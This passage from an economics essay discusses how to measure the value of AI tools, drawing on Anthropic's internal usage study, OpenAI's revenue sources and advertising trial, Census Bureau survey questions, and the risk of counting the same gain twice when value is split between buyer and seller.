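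Anthropic was studying its own staff's use of a product it sells. In an earlier study, it acknowledged that its engineers were in a privileged position because they had early access to the newest tools and worked in a relatively stable field. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so high use is partly company policy. Agent hours and commits measure activity, and wider data on programmers normally show much larger gains in commits than in releases. This study is good evidence that human attention becomes scarce when agents do most of the work, but it does not show how much more the company produced that customers wanted.

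### Where AI makers' revenue comes from

Customers' spending on AI gives a rough idea of which uses they value. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue and that it expected their share to equal consumers' by the end of the year. It had more than 50 million subscribers, about one for every 18 weekly users. Its business side has kept growing. By late September, 2.5 million businesses used its products, and ChatGPT Work and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

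OpenAI's business revenue comes both from add-on use, such as an insurer buying chatbot licences for its clerks, and from start-ups that build new applications on its models. Some consumers also use their paid subscriptions at work. The consumer half of revenue understates what the chatbot is worth, because most users pay nothing.

OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising. Its trial of adverts reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. If adverts become a major source of income, the best-known new AI application will earn money in the same way as the systems Bresnahan described.

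In the survey question that DeLong quotes, the US Census Bureau asks only whether a business used AI tools in the past two weeks to help produce goods or services. The kettle shop with its drafting tool and a start-up that sells a refund assistant would both answer yes. The Bureau could tell them apart by also asking whether the firm sells anything that would not work without AI. It could distinguish add-on use from redesign by asking whether the firm had changed jobs or approvals because of AI.

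### How one tool can count as both

Even with better surveys, AI tools would be hard to classify because a single tool can belong to more than one category. A coding assistant is a new application for the company that sells it and an addition to an existing process for the company whose programmers use it. If the buyer also changes how it reviews code, the assistant becomes part of a redesigned process.

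Adding the value businesses get from AI tools, before subtracting the tools' cost, to the sellers' revenue counts some of that value twice. The customer-support software company that ordered twice as many pull requests was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026. If the extra code were worth $2,000 a month per developer before that cost, the company would be $1,144 better off and Anthropic would receive the other $856. Crediting $2,000 to add-on use and $856 to new applications would give a total of $2,856, which counts the $856 twice.

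Dividing the $2,000 correctly between buyer and seller shows who received the value, but not which way of using AI produced it. The company needed a new product to get the gain, and the product would have been worth little without existing programming work to add it to. Studies of buyers will tend to credit add-on use and redesign, while studies of sellers will tend to credit new applications, even when they measure the same tool.
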